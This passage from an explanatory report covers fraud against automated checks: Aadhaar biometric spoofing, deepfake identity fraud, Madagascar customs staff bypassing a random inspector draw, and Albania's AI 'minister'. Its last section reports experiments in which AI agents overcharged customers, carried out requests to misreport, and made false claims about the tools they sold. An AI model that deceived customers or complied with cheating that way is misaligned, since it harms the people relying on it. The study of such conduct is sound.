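| Wages claimed for real households that received nothing | 26% of job cards | down by about 8 percentage points |
| Bribes to collect wages | 2% of workers | no significant change |

The smartcards mainly reduced the theft of wages claimed in the names of real people who had not worked. Once a person had a card, an official could no longer draw wages in their name without them finding out. Officials seem to have responded by giving these people real work, since the share of households that worked on the scheme rose from 42% to 49%. Officials could still claim wages for invented households because the government kept paying people without a card, and only about half of payments used the new system.

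The researchers also checked whether the theft had moved elsewhere. Officials could have made up their losses by claiming more wages overall, but official spending did not rise, probably because the state capped local budgets. They could have charged people more to join the pension list, but such bribes became slightly rarer, if anything. The researchers could not measure theft from other programmes, but they think it was limited because the official who ran the wage scheme in each village ran nothing else. Customs fraud in the Philippines had another route available, while here the budget cap and the officials' limited duties closed the obvious ones.

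The system reduced leakage by an estimated $38.5 million a year and cost about $4 million. The new way of delivering cash sped up payments for people with and without cards. Theft fell only among people who had received cards, although this comparison was not randomised.

### When stricter checks shut people out

Andhra Pradesh let people without a card collect their money. The state of Jharkhand was stricter with subsidised food, requiring a check against Aadhaar, India's national identity system, which links a 12-digit number to a person's fingerprints, irises and face. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) found that corruption fell, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

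Jharkhand first required fingerprint checks in ration shops, which by itself did not reduce theft. Theft fell substantially only after the state began using the records of these checks to decide how much grain each shop should receive.

Suppose a shop's customers are entitled to 500 kilograms of grain a month, and the records show that the shop handed over 400. The government assumes that the other 100 kilograms are still in the shop and sends only 400 the next month. If the dealer has already sold the 100 kilograms, the shop is now 100 short of what its customers are owed. The government spends less, and anyone who looks only at its accounts would count the whole saving as fraud prevented, even though some of it comes from honest customers getting less grain.

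Face checks are now spreading in India, partly because manual work and age wear fingerprints down. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI records 221 crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in August 2025* (2025) reports 186 million face checks that month, three times as many as a year earlier. If 1% of these checks wrongly rejected someone, nearly 2 million would fail each month. Tyagi, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes how the system dropped children in Bihar, Jharkhand and Karnataka from a food programme after their mothers' faces no longer matched the photographs in the database.

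Indian law requires organisations to offer another way to prove identity and forbids them to refuse service to somebody who cannot pass an Aadhaar check, as the government told the Parliament of India. But a mother at a food centre depends on the worker there to know and apply this rule. The rule is becoming more important because refills of subsidised cooking gas require a biometric check from 1 October 2026, as Burt (2026) reports in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory*.

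### Copied fingerprints

Many Indians withdraw cash from a local agent with a small terminal instead of going to a bank branch. The customer needs an Aadhaar number and a fingerprint, but no card or PIN. This suits people who cannot read, but anyone with the number and a copy of the fingerprint can empty the account. India's home ministry told a parliamentary committee that fraudsters were doing this with rubber fingers, according to Biometric Update's *India envisages additional measures against growing Aadhaar-enabled payments fraud*.

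A copied fingerprint, like a copied magnetic stripe, works more than once, and unlike a bank card, a finger can't be replaced. Fraud can continue even if, as the identity authority states, it knows of no case of cloned Aadhaar data, because people leave fingerprints elsewhere, including on property papers. Biometric Update's *Missing fingerprint liveness detection opens the door for Aadhaar spoofing attacks* reports that Karnataka decided to hide the first eight digits of the Aadhaar number on registration documents.

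Official counts of the problem differ widely. Those below come from the Indian Ministry of Finance's *Aadhaar-enabled Payment System* (2023), the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Biometric Cloning for Financial Fraud* (2024) and a parliamentary answer in TaxGuru's *Rise in Digital Payment Frauds* (2026).

| What the figure counts | Period | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the central bank's ombudsman | November 2021 to March 2022 | 293 |
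| Complaints to the central bank's ombudsman | April 2022 to March 2023 | 1,829 |
| Reports by citizens to the national cybercrime portal | until July 2024 | about 29,000 |
| Frauds reported by banks | April 2024 to March 2025 | 366 |
| Frauds reported by banks | April 2025 to March 2026 | 3,319 |

All these figures cover fraud in Aadhaar payments generally, and the national crime bureau does not count copied biometrics separately. Agents probably tricked some victims by pressing them to scan a finger twice.

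Both apparent surges are smaller than they look. The ombudsman's first period lasted only 140 days, so complaints per day rose by a factor of 2.4, not six. The banks' figures rose ninefold, but since July 2024 banks have reported only payment frauds that they conclude were committed against the bank itself. Their reports of all digital payment fraud fell from 293,239 to 5,997 in two years for the same reason, so the fall doesn't show that such fraud had almost disappeared in India.

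The banks' 3,319 cases involved 21.9 million rupees, or about 6,600 rupees each. Cash withdrawals through the system total at least 2.86 trillion rupees a year, based on figures in IANS's *Aadhaar-based cash deposits jump 42-fold in four years, RBI report shows* (2026). That would put the fraud rate below a tenth of a basis point, compared with 5.7 basis points for British cards. But the national cybercrime centre received 1.3 million complaints of online financial fraud in 2023 and attributed 11% of cases to Aadhaar payments, according to Biometric Update's *India's Aadhaar payment system AePS sees rising financial fraud cases*. If that share applies to all the complaints, there were about 143,000 cases. At 6,600 rupees each, the fraud rate would be about 3.3 basis points, some forty times the rate calculated from the banks' cases.

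The identity authority responded with AI software that checks whether a fingerprint comes from a living finger, and the payments operator limited withdrawals to 50,000 rupees a month. Agents must now also scan their own fingerprint for each transaction, which links a fraudulent withdrawal to the agent who handled it. But Biometric Update reported that the software was apparently not working in Karnataka, and the cybercrime centre traced cases to fingerprint readers that lacked such a check.

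### AI-made faces, documents and damage photographs

A fraudster who uses a rubber finger to fool a fingerprint reader still has to visit an agent or work with one. Many banks and insurers now check people and claims remotely, by asking for a selfie, a photographed identity card or a picture of a dented car. The applicant's own phone is then the sensor, so a fraudster controls everything the system receives.

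Hong Kong police described a case in early 2024 in which criminals used eight stolen identity cards to make 90 loan applications and open 54 bank accounts. At least 20 times, they used AI to imitate the face on the card and get past a facial recognition check. Later that year FinCEN, the financial crime unit of the US Treasury, warned banks that their reports of suspected deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, video or audio), often in identity documents, had increased since 2023. These reports record suspicions and can include applications that banks stopped without losing money.

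Companies that sell identity checks publish more dramatic figures. Entrust, one of them, reported in late 2024 that a deepfake attempt occurred every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year. This figure counts only attempts that its customers' systems caught, so it doesn't measure how many others got through or what they cost. The count also rises when Entrust gains customers or improves its detector, and Entrust benefits financially when people are alarmed about deepfakes.

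Insurers' figures have similar limits. Allianz reported that cases of doctored images and documents in British claims rose by 300% between 2021–22 and 2022–23, but the starting number is unstated, so this could mean 10 cases becoming 40 or 10,000 becoming 40,000. The tools for faking images and for detecting fakes have both improved greatly since then, so none of these numbers is a good guide to the present scale.

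When a victim sends the money, losses are easier to count than fakes. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about 200 million Hong Kong dollars after a video call with AI-made versions of colleagues. A company can prevent losses from such payment scams by confirming the order through another channel, however convincing the faces are. But an insurer that pays a false claim may never learn that it lost anything, because its records show an honest customer with a dented car. Similarly, a car owner who doesn't know a repair was needless is left satisfied.

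### What makes a fake worth making

Suppose a fake costs *C* to make, passes the check with probability *p*, and earns *v* each time it passes. Someone who can use it *n* times gains

*n* · *p* · *v* − *C*

If a copied fingerprint costs 2,000, passes half the time and earns 1,000 each time it passes, using it once loses 1,500 on average, while using it ten times earns 3,000. A payment limit lowers the earnings per pass, a liveness check lowers the chance of passing, and the chip on a payment card limits the number of uses to one. The copied fingerprint is profitable mainly because it can be reused until the victim notices.

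| Check | Cost of a fake | Can it be reused? | Possible second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air monitor | a truck, water and staff who may talk | no, the spraying has to continue | satellite data |
| Fingerprint payment | low once someone has the print | yes, until the owner blocks it | an alert to the customer's phone |
| Photograph of damage | close to nothing | often, if insurers do not share claims | an assessor who sees the car |

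AI weakens defences that detect reused evidence. Insurers can compare claims to find a photograph that somebody has already submitted, but a fraudster who can make a new picture for almost nothing does not need to reuse an old one. Insurers then have to rely more on the second source.

A second source of evidence has to be independent of the first. If one check misses half of all fakes and a second, unrelated check also misses half, only a quarter get through. If both examine the same photograph for the same flaws, the second may catch nothing more. Satellites were useful in China because cities could not spray them or award contracts to their operators. In Andhra Pradesh, the second source was a household survey, without which the missing wages would have appeared to have been paid. HKUST recommends that China add satellite and mobile sensors to its network as regular checks.

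An insurer does not need to pay for a second look at every claim. Suppose a false claim pays £600 and sending an assessor costs £100. Inspecting one claim in ten, chosen at random, costs an average of £10 per claim. A cheat then gains £600 nine times in ten, so cheating loses money on average once the penalty for being caught exceeds £5,400.

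## Can an automated system be captured by the people who run it?

Random inspection deters cheating only if nobody can choose the inspector. At Madagascar's main port, software is supposed to assign each import declaration to an inspector at random, but staff appear to have steered some of the most valuable ones to inspectors who would go easy on them. The steering almost stopped when an outside body took over the random assignment, and resumed when staff found a way to keep some declarations out of it. Outsiders also take over automated systems, but insiders already have access. In Albania, prosecutors are investigating the agency that built an AI "minister" meant to keep tenders honest.

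### A draw meant to separate inspectors from brokers

Madagascar collects 48% of its tax revenue at the border, most of it in the port of Toamasina, where about 16 inspectors work. Importers usually hire a customs broker, who declares the type, weight and value of the goods online. An inspector then accepts or corrects the declaration. The most common customs fraud in the country is undervaluing goods, which is much easier if the inspector is willing to overlook it.

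The software assigns each new declaration to the logged-in inspector with the fewest cases waiting. Fast inspectors therefore get more declarations, but which brokers these come from should be random. More than 100 customs agencies use the same software, and random assignment is its default setting. The port manager can reassign a declaration, for example when an inspector is absent, and did so in 6% of cases.

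*Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) describes conditions that favor corruption in Toamasina. Brokers and officials belong to the same small elite, and many brokers used to work for customs. Inspectors earned about $11,000 a year, 21 times the country's average income per head, plus a share of the fines they issued. Even so, only 23% of the inspectors who answered a 2017 survey believed their colleagues acted with integrity, and only 6% said customs punished unethical conduct.

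### Finding pairs that meet too often

If the draw is honest, an inspector should handle about the same share of every broker's declarations. Suppose an inspector handles a share *p* of all declarations in half a year, and *x* of the *n* declarations from one broker. The excess share for that pair is

*x*/*n* − *p*

An inspector who handles one declaration in 16 should get about 11 of the 173 that a typical broker registers in half a year. By chance the number might be 8 or 15, but it would very rarely exceed 20. If the inspector got 40, the excess share would be 40/173 − 1/16, or about 17 percentage points.

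To estimate the effect of chance, Chalendard and colleagues simulated the draw 10,000 times for each of 1,000 plausible sets of inspectors' working speeds. They flagged an inspector-broker pair only if its actual count exceeded 99% of the simulated counts for at least 99% of those sets. In a typical half-year, there are 16 inspectors and 46 brokers, or 736 possible pairs. Even a looser test would flag only about seven of these by chance, too few to explain the result.

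Between January 2015 and November 2017, flagged pairs handled 10.3% of declarations, or 10.1% by a second method that allowed for inspectors' working days and other differences. Where nobody had anything to gain, the share was far lower, at 0% among goods that owed no tax and 1% among goods from trusted firms, which nobody inspects.

The software's initial assignments already broke the rule, so the tampering took place mainly in the IT department, though the port manager's reassignments made the skew worse. An external auditor noticed that staff were using the IT administrator account, which can override basic settings, several times a day instead of a few times a year. The auditor also noted long queues outside the office of the head of IT, who normally had no reason to meet clients.

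### Why the study infers bribes

Nobody observed a payment. Chalendard and colleagues infer bribes from which declarations the favoured inspectors received and how they treated them.

Flagged pairs handled the declarations where cheating could save the most tax. Half of these declarations could have owed more than $20,000, compared with a quarter of the others. Declarations with a higher excess share also tended to have higher tax rates, higher risk scores and lower declared prices for the same goods. An honest inspector would have checked them more closely, but for every additional 10 points of excess share, inspectors cleared them about four hours faster and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to record fraud, compared with an average fraud rate of 8%.

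There are innocent reasons why an inspector might treat one broker's declarations more leniently, and the study tests several of them:

- Inspectors may need less time with a broker they know well. Adjusting for the number of past dealings between the two barely changed the results.
- Busy inspectors may skim. Adjusting for workload made little difference either.
- IT staff may have sent dubious goods to inspectors who knew little about them. But even when the study compared the same inspector's handling of the same kind of product, flagged declarations had lower prices and smaller corrections.

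When the researchers confronted the port manager with their early analysis, he acknowledged that manipulation was common. Corruption is therefore by far the most likely explanation. But the data do not show who paid whom, how the money was divided or who started the scheme, so they are not enough to convict any particular inspector.

The test can also miss corruption, because a broker can bribe an inspector whom the draw has honestly assigned. If every inspector at a port took bribes on the same terms, nobody would need to tamper with the draw, and the test would find nothing.

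### The corrupt inspectors looked like the best ones

An average declaration from a flagged pair brought in $11,423 in tax. If inspectors had treated it like any other, it would have brought in another $2,962, or 26% more. Because these declarations made up about a tenth of the total, the port's revenue would have been about 3% higher. These figures are rough because Chalendard and colleagues had to estimate the goods' true value from the prices that exporting countries reported.

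In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55% of the losses. The worst inspector cost the state about $677,000, about sixty times an inspector's yearly salary, although others presumably shared the proceeds. But that inspector also collected $6.5 million, compared with $4.8 million for the average inspector.

Suppose the tax due is $30,000 on each large declaration and $4,000 on each small one. An honest inspector who gets 25 large and 75 small declarations collects $1,050,000. A corrupt inspector gets 50 of each and waives a fifth of the tax on the large ones. That inspector collects $1,400,000, a third more than the honest one, even though $300,000 of the tax due goes uncollected.

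Customs paid bonuses to inspectors who ranked highest for speed, fraud detection and revenue. The corrupt scheme would have raised an inspector's ranking on speed and revenue. A manager who looked only at tax collected would have promoted the wrong people, and an algorithm trained on the same figures would have done no better.

### When an outside body took over the draw

After seeing a preliminary version of the study, the head of Madagascar's customs punished some inspectors, pushed others towards retirement and suspended the head of IT. On 18 November 2017, GasyNet, an outside company that already helped customs assess risks, took over the draw and used its own software to assign inspectors. Excessive pairing then fell almost to zero.

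The manipulation returned about four months later. GasyNet's software received an automatic notice whenever a broker registered a declaration, but someone in the customs IT department had worked out how to switch the notices off temporarily. Declarations registered during those intervals never reached the outside draw. Over the first year, staff withheld 1,275 of 17,736 declarations (7.2%) this way.

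Not all of the withheld declarations were part of a corrupt deal, since an honest broker might have registered goods while the notices were off. But 36% of them went to an inspector who handled too much of that broker's business, often the same inspector as before the reform.

| | Before the reform | First year of the outside draw |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect declarations | 10.3% (flagged pairs) | about 2.6% (withheld and handled by flagged pairs) |
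| Extra tax each should have brought in | $2,962, or 26% | $11,223, or 130% |
| Loss as a share of the port's revenue | about 3% | about 2.6% |

The number of suspect declarations fell by about three quarters, but the tax loss barely fell, so the tax lost per declaration jumped. Part of this jump comes from better measurement, because the flagged pairs before the reform also included honest declarations that lowered the average. The rest seems to come from the scheme concentrating on the most profitable goods. The broker and staff had to agree on a time to switch off the notices, which was probably worth the trouble only for large sums. Similarly, inspections in the Philippines pushed the importers with the most duty at stake into export zones.

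The 2.6% is also an average over a year in which the new trick operated for only about eight months. If the first four months had no losses, the rate in the remaining eight was about 3.9%, higher than before the reform. Tax per declaration rose in the first months of the outside draw, but the gain did not last.

The outside draw still worked for the other 92.8% of declarations. Inspectors and brokers were rarely paired too often, except in some months when several inspectors were on strike and the rest had to cover for them. The few excessive pairings were not linked to risky goods, and inspectors did not treat them more leniently. The reform was not a clean experiment, because the punishments came at about the same time and may have frightened some staff into behaving. But excessive pairing returned only among declarations that bypassed GasyNet, which suggests that the draw was the main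 reason for the improvement.

GasyNet's system handled 92.8% of cases correctly. Corrupt staff chose when to switch off the notices, so the other 7.2% matter more than random failures would. Customs eventually stopped the manipulation with better IT infrastructure.

### Albania's AI "minister"

There is little sign that Diella, the AI system that Prime Minister Edi Rama put in charge of tenders in September 2025, does the job. Shehu reports that it first appeared as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it guides citizens through public services. Anliker writes in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung that its task is to compare bids independently. But in February 2026 an IT expert told Shehu there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. The government has promised that people will be able to audit Diella's decisions, but as of August it had not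 fully explained how the system would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

Charter 97 (2026) reports a more favourable assessment from experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations, who in December 2025 credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, although they called Albania's overall compliance with EU standards "problematic". Such an improvement within three months seems implausible, because Diella is a chatbot with no known part in the decisions.

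Rama still presents the project as a success. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he said at the United Nations in September 2026 that its purpose was to make services more accessible and the state more accountable.

#### What prosecutors allege

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which built Diella, also runs e-Albania and many of the state's databases and IT systems. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. The investigation covers 19 tenders worth up to about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the group chose winners in advance, inflated contract values and used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw their complaints. They also allege that a businessman was held against his will to make him drop a challenge.

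No court has ruled on these allegations. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and the published accusations concern people and contracts, not tampering with the software.

Courts ordered the first measures in December 2025, placing AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported that the two businessmen whom prosecutors regard as the group's leaders had evaded police. French police caught one of them in July 2026, and Albanian police arrested the other in August. By mid-August prosecutors had brought accusations against several people but indicted nobody. On 3 November the former director was still under investigation, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. The High Court had replaced her house arrest with a duty to report to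 the authorities twice a month and a ban on leaving the country.

#### What a bid-comparing program would miss

If the allegations are true, an unrigged program for comparing bids would not have stopped the fraud. Suppose three firms would offer to build a system for €8 million, €9 million and €10 million. Someone threatens the two cheaper firms, so they don't bid. The program receives only the €10 million bid and correctly selects it as the best. The state overpays by €2 million, and the record shows no human involvement in the tender.

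The program could help if it looked for warning signs such as tenders with only one bidder or firms that repeatedly withdraw complaints. But AKSHI would then be running a system that checks AKSHI's own tenders. Whoever controls the program could leave out the warning signs or decide which tenders it examines, as the customs IT staff did in Toamasina. A record of Diella's decisions would not reveal this unless it also listed the tenders that Diella never received.

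### The programmer who knew the winning numbers

An insider who writes the software for an automated system can capture it with a small change to the code. Eddie Tipton was head of information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs lottery games for many American states. He wrote the program that drew the winning numbers in several of them, and added code that made the result predictable on a few dates each year. He and his accomplices bought winning tickets in several states. In 2017 he pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison.

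Testing the numbers would probably not have caught Tipton. A game with two draws a week has 104 a year, and if a programmer rigs two of them, the other 102 are still random. Even the rigged numbers look like any others. The fraud came to light through the search for the ticket's buyer. A lawyer tried to claim a prize of more than $14 million for a trust without naming the buyer, and the Iowa lottery refused to pay. Investigators later released a shop's security video of the purchase, and people who knew Tipton recognised him.

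### Outside control, logs and statistical checks

The Madagascar case lets us compare three kinds of protection against insiders, because each either worked there for a time or was missing.

| Safeguard | What it does | How insiders can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside control | keeps staff from choosing the result | withhold cases, or win over the outside body |
| Complete logs | show who did what and when | edit the log, or rely on nobody reading it |
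| Statistical checks | find suspicious patterns without a confession | keep each pattern small, or involve everybody |

Outside control produced the largest and quickest improvement in Toamasina, but GasyNet's software could assign only the declarations that customs sent to it. Customs could have closed this gap by refusing to release goods without a number from GasyNet's draw, so that switching off the notices would have delayed the favoured goods instead of speeding them up. The outside body can also become a target for capture, as it did in China, where cities gave contracts to the companies that ran their pollution monitors.

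To find the withheld declarations, GasyNet only had to compare the list of declarations it had assigned with the list that had cleared customs, about 50 a day. But the trick came to light only in November 2018, about eight months after it began.

Better logs would also have made the original scheme easier to prove. The customs software didn't record which inspectors were logged in at a given time or exactly when it assigned each declaration. From those records, an auditor could have checked every assignment against the rule and identified the declarations that were assigned in violation of it. Chalendard and colleagues instead had to use half-year totals, which mixed honest declarations with manipulated ones. The port manager's reassignments were recorded, so the study could separate the manager's part from the IT department's. A fuller log would have needed protection from the IT staff,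 whose administrator account could override the system's basic settings.

Statistical checks need no new equipment, can uncover a scheme that has run for years, and use data that corrupt staff have no reason to falsify until they learn about the test. After that, they can adapt. In the example of the broker with 173 declarations, an inspector who should get 11 could take 19 without standing out. A broker who bribed five inspectors could then steer about 40 extra declarations to them, nearly a quarter of the broker's business, without any one pair looking suspicious. A test of how the broker's declarations are spread across all inspectors might still catch this. As a further safeguard, an inspector from another port could re-inspect a few shipments and compare the results. This would also expose a port where every inspector takes bribes, which the test of pairings cannot do.

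Detecting misconduct depends on someone in charge wanting to know about it. The head of Madagascar's customs gave the researchers detailed records and acted on what they found, and they thank him in their paper for reforms carried out "at high personal cost". In Albania, an outsider could look for tenders with a single bidder or a string of withdrawn complaints, but some of AKSHI's tenders were state secrets. Prosecutors can demand those files, but journalists and rival bidders cannot.

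## What happens when AI agents advise, sell and buy?

AI agents can cheat without being tampered with, whereas customs staff in Toamasina had to interfere with the software to carry out their scheme. In experiments, AI experts charged for repairs they had not done, and AI sellers whose only instruction was to win more customers advertised features that their products lacked. How much they cheated depended on the model and sometimes on a single sentence in its instructions. Customers did better when the expert had to solve their problem, or when they could see which goal the AI was pursuing. Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial markets, and many of the models are now old.

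### AI experts in the repair market

Erlei's experiments use the simple repair market with a big and a small problem to study what changes when the expert is an AI model. Four experts compete for four customers and meet them only once. Each expert posts prices for the big and the small repair. A customer sees the prices and either commits to one expert or leaves with 1.6. The expert then diagnoses the problem, chooses a repair and decides what to charge. If every customer gets the right repair, the eight players together gain 24 on average.

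At first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, played all eight roles. When experts were not liable for solving the problem, no AI customer in any simulated market chose an expert, and the four customers in each market ended with 1.6 each, or 6.4 in total. This happened even when customers could see which repair they received, although in theory that is enough for an honest market.

The AI experts charged too much. When customers can check nothing, competition should push the price of the big repair down to 3, but no AI expert went that low. The AI customers also assumed that the experts would cheat, and they were often right. Experts whose goal was to maximise their own income always did the small repair and charged for the big one, and experts with no stated goal often cheated too. Experts whose goal was fairness, or the largest combined gain for both sides, mostly did honest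 repairs, but customers could not see these goals and avoided them too. With liability, every AI customer bought and the market reached the full 24.

When customers had no protection, people did much better than AI agents. Erlei recruited about 300 people online for each role, and roughly two thirds of the customers chose an expert even when they could check nothing. Only 15% to 20% of the experts overcharged, although they had no reputation to lose in the game. When the same kind of customers faced AI experts that maximised their own income, only 44% to 50% bought. The AI experts still earned more than the human ones because they overcharged every customer. A business could therefore gain by using such an expert even as the market shrank.

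Prices that signalled honesty in human markets misled customers when an AI model copied them. Suppose customers can see which repair they get, and an expert charges 8 for the big one and 4 for the small one. After costs of 6 and 2, the expert earns 2 either way and has no reason to choose the wrong repair. After Erlei showed the model data from the human markets, it set exactly these prices, and about two thirds of customers chose it, as many as chose human experts. The model then did the small repair every time. Customers with a big problem paid 4 and still had the problem, although the big repair would have earned the model just as much.

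#### Showing customers the AI's goal

Erlei next let human experts hand their decisions to the AI. Most did, and more did so when they could choose its goal. The most popular goals were maximising the expert's own income and the combined gain of expert and customer, while about a fifth of these experts chose equal outcomes. In some markets customers could see the goal, and in others they saw only that the expert was using an AI.

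| Market with no liability and no way to check the repair | Share of the possible gain reached |
|---|---|
| AI experts and AI customers | 27% |
| AI experts and human customers | 37% to 38% |
| Human experts and human customers | 61% |
| Human experts who can use an AI, with its goal hidden | 52% |
| Human experts who can use an AI, with its goal visible | 74% |

When the goals became visible, the share of customers who chose a selfish AI fell from 53% to 11%, and the share who chose an AI that maximised the combined gain rose from 20% to 58%. But experts have a reason to prefer secrecy, because they earned the most, 1.9 each, when every AI was selfish and customers did not know it. They earned 1.5 when they chose the goals themselves and customers could see them. Customers gained 1.2 on average in the first case and 2.9 in the second.

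Disclosure worked in the experiment because Erlei guaranteed that it was true. The experts also chose their AI's goal without knowing that customers might see it, so nobody picked a generous goal to impress them. A real company could publish one goal and run its software on another, and its customers would have no way to check. Erlei suggests that regulation may be necessary to make such disclosures credible.

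With liability in place, hiding or showing the AI's goal made no significant difference, so the disclosure rule was unnecessary. But liability does not stop overcharging. In the simulations with liability, an AI that maximised the combined gain overcharged customers 92% of the time, because overcharging leaves that total unchanged. An AI whose goal was fairness charged the honest price 98% of the time.

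### People cheat more through a machine

The experts in these markets could let an AI cheat for them without deciding on any particular lie. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether delegating in this way makes people less honest. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

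Some participants reported their die rolls themselves, and 95% of them were honest. Others had to use software. Of those who wrote a rule for each number on the die, about 75% were honest. Of those who chose one of three sets of examples to train the software, about half were honest. The last group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose full accuracy. Participants who turned the dial towards profit could leave the lie to the software, without having to write a rule such as reporting a 1 as a 6.

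The stakes were tiny, and all the participants were online volunteers in the United States. People who could lose a job or a licence may behave differently. In later studies by the same team, 74% of participants said they would rather do such a task themselves in future, so some of the risk depends on whether employers and apps let them.

#### Who carries out the order?

People also wrote instructions in their own words for a human helper and for an AI model. In the die game, they were about as likely to ask the AI model to cheat as they were to ask the human. In a game about declaring income for tax, they asked the AI model to cheat slightly more. On average, they wanted it to declare 82.9% of the income, compared with 85.0% for the human.

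Human and AI helpers differed much more in how often they carried out requests to cheat than in the requests they received. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, people carried out 42% of the requests for full cheating in the die game, and OpenAI's GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax game, the figures were 26% and 61%. The human helpers gave up a bonus when they refused. At the die-game rates, replacing human helpers with GPT-4 would more than double the amount of full cheating, even if people requested it no more often.

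Köbis and colleagues then added warnings to the instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity changed little for three of the four models. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best. Such bans are hard to use widely, because somebody has to write one for every task, and a user who wants to cheat will not add one. The newest of the four models dates from 2024, so today's models may refuse more often.

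### AI sellers that only want to be chosen

A vendor who tells an AI agent to get more customers is, in effect, telling it to put more weight on profit. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI sellers respond to such an instruction in a market where the truth of every claim was known.

The goods were data tools, small programs that AI agents call when they need information. Many vendors offer similar tools, and an agent chooses among them by reading short descriptions. Tang and colleagues took ten tools for Amazon data and ten for Instagram data from an online store. For each platform they set 360 questions, such as the price or bestseller rank of a particular product. They then ran every tool on every product or account to see which questions it could answer. The best Amazon tool answered 92% of the questions, and four of the ten answered none.

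An AI buyer received one question and the ten tool descriptions in random order, then picked a tool. Each tool had an AI seller, which knew what its own tool returned and saw every competitor's description and how often buyers had chosen each tool. The seller's instructions gave its objective as "to be selected more often in the next round" and did not mention honesty or exaggeration. After each round of 360 questions, it could rewrite its description within 300 characters. All tools cost the same, so sellers could compete only through their descriptions.

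Five models took turns as the sellers, and with all five the tool descriptions came to include more claims, some about data that the tools mostly failed to return. With four of the models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), this did buyers little harm. Buyers' success never ended more than seven points below where it began, and it ended higher in 11 of 16 markets, because a description that lists what a tool returns helps buyers choose. The effect on sellers was larger. On Amazon, the best tool's share of buyers' choices fell from about 63% to 21% with DeepSeek's model, and most of that share went to other good tools.

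#### How buyers ended up choosing by list position

With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, buyers' success fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. One tool shows how this happened. It was a database of Amazon sellers' contact details and could not answer any question in the test. At first its description was accurate, and nobody chose it. From the fourth round its AI seller described it as a product tool, copying the opening sentence and list of features of the most popular competitors, and buyers chose it up to 53 times a round. Twice the seller went back to describing a contact database, and each time buyers stopped choosing it until the seller copied the product tools again.

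Other sellers did the same, and the ten descriptions grew so alike that buyers learned nothing from them. Buyers then took the first tool on the list for 61% to 79% of the questions, compared with 8% to 25% in the other markets. Because the list was in random order, this amounted to picking a tool at random, and a random Amazon tool answers only 28% of the questions.

Each seller had seen a real record of its tool's output, so these false claims were not honest mistakes. About half of what the Gemini sellers claimed was missing from that record. The number of such claims rose within the first three rewrites, before or as buyers' success began to fall, so a marketplace that tracked it could have had early warning of the decline.

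The market also lacked things that would slow this down in real life. Each question went to a buyer with no memory of earlier failures, whereas a real customer can avoid a tool that has already proved useless. Buyers saw no reviews, vendor names or usage counts. Even in real markets, though, reviews and usage counts can be faked, and new customers have no experience to draw on.

#### One sentence about honesty

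Tang and colleagues reran the Amazon market with two new versions of the sellers' instructions. One also asked sellers to describe only what the tool returns. The other said that the seller's revenue depended entirely on how often buyers chose it.

| Sellers' instruction | Buyers' success with Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers | Buyers' success with GPT-5.6 Sol sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Be chosen more often | 41% | 92% |
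| The same, and describe only what the tool returns | 94% | 93% |
| Revenue depends entirely on being chosen | 30% | 92% |

These figures are averages over the fifth to ninth rounds, so the first is higher than the 30% that buyers ended with in the longer runs. The honesty request solved the problem completely, but the vendor writes the seller's instructions and earns more by leaving the request out. The vendors of the four useless Amazon tools had the most to gain. A better option is for the marketplace to watch the tools run and show what each one returned next to what its seller claims. Tang and colleagues recommend this and also want developers to test models as sellers before companies use them in that role.

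### What sways an AI buyer

AI buyers chose well in the tool market while the descriptions were informative. Shopping sites give them more cues, some of which are unrelated to the product. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, and randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings and labels. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 tended to choose from the left column, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the right. Instructing the models to ignore position barely helped.

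Labels also affected the agents' choices. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" label raised that chance to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. Because the agents trusted the shop's own recommendation more than advertising, the shop gains power over sales and can charge sellers for it.

The agents' response to ratings makes fake reviews more valuable and lets sellers who buy them gain sales without persuading any human reader. An extra 0.1 stars raised the same product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 15% and 20%. By the same estimates, an extra 0.2 stars, about the rise that followed the review campaigns on Facebook, would raise it to between 23% and 37%.

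#### Rewriting the description for the machine

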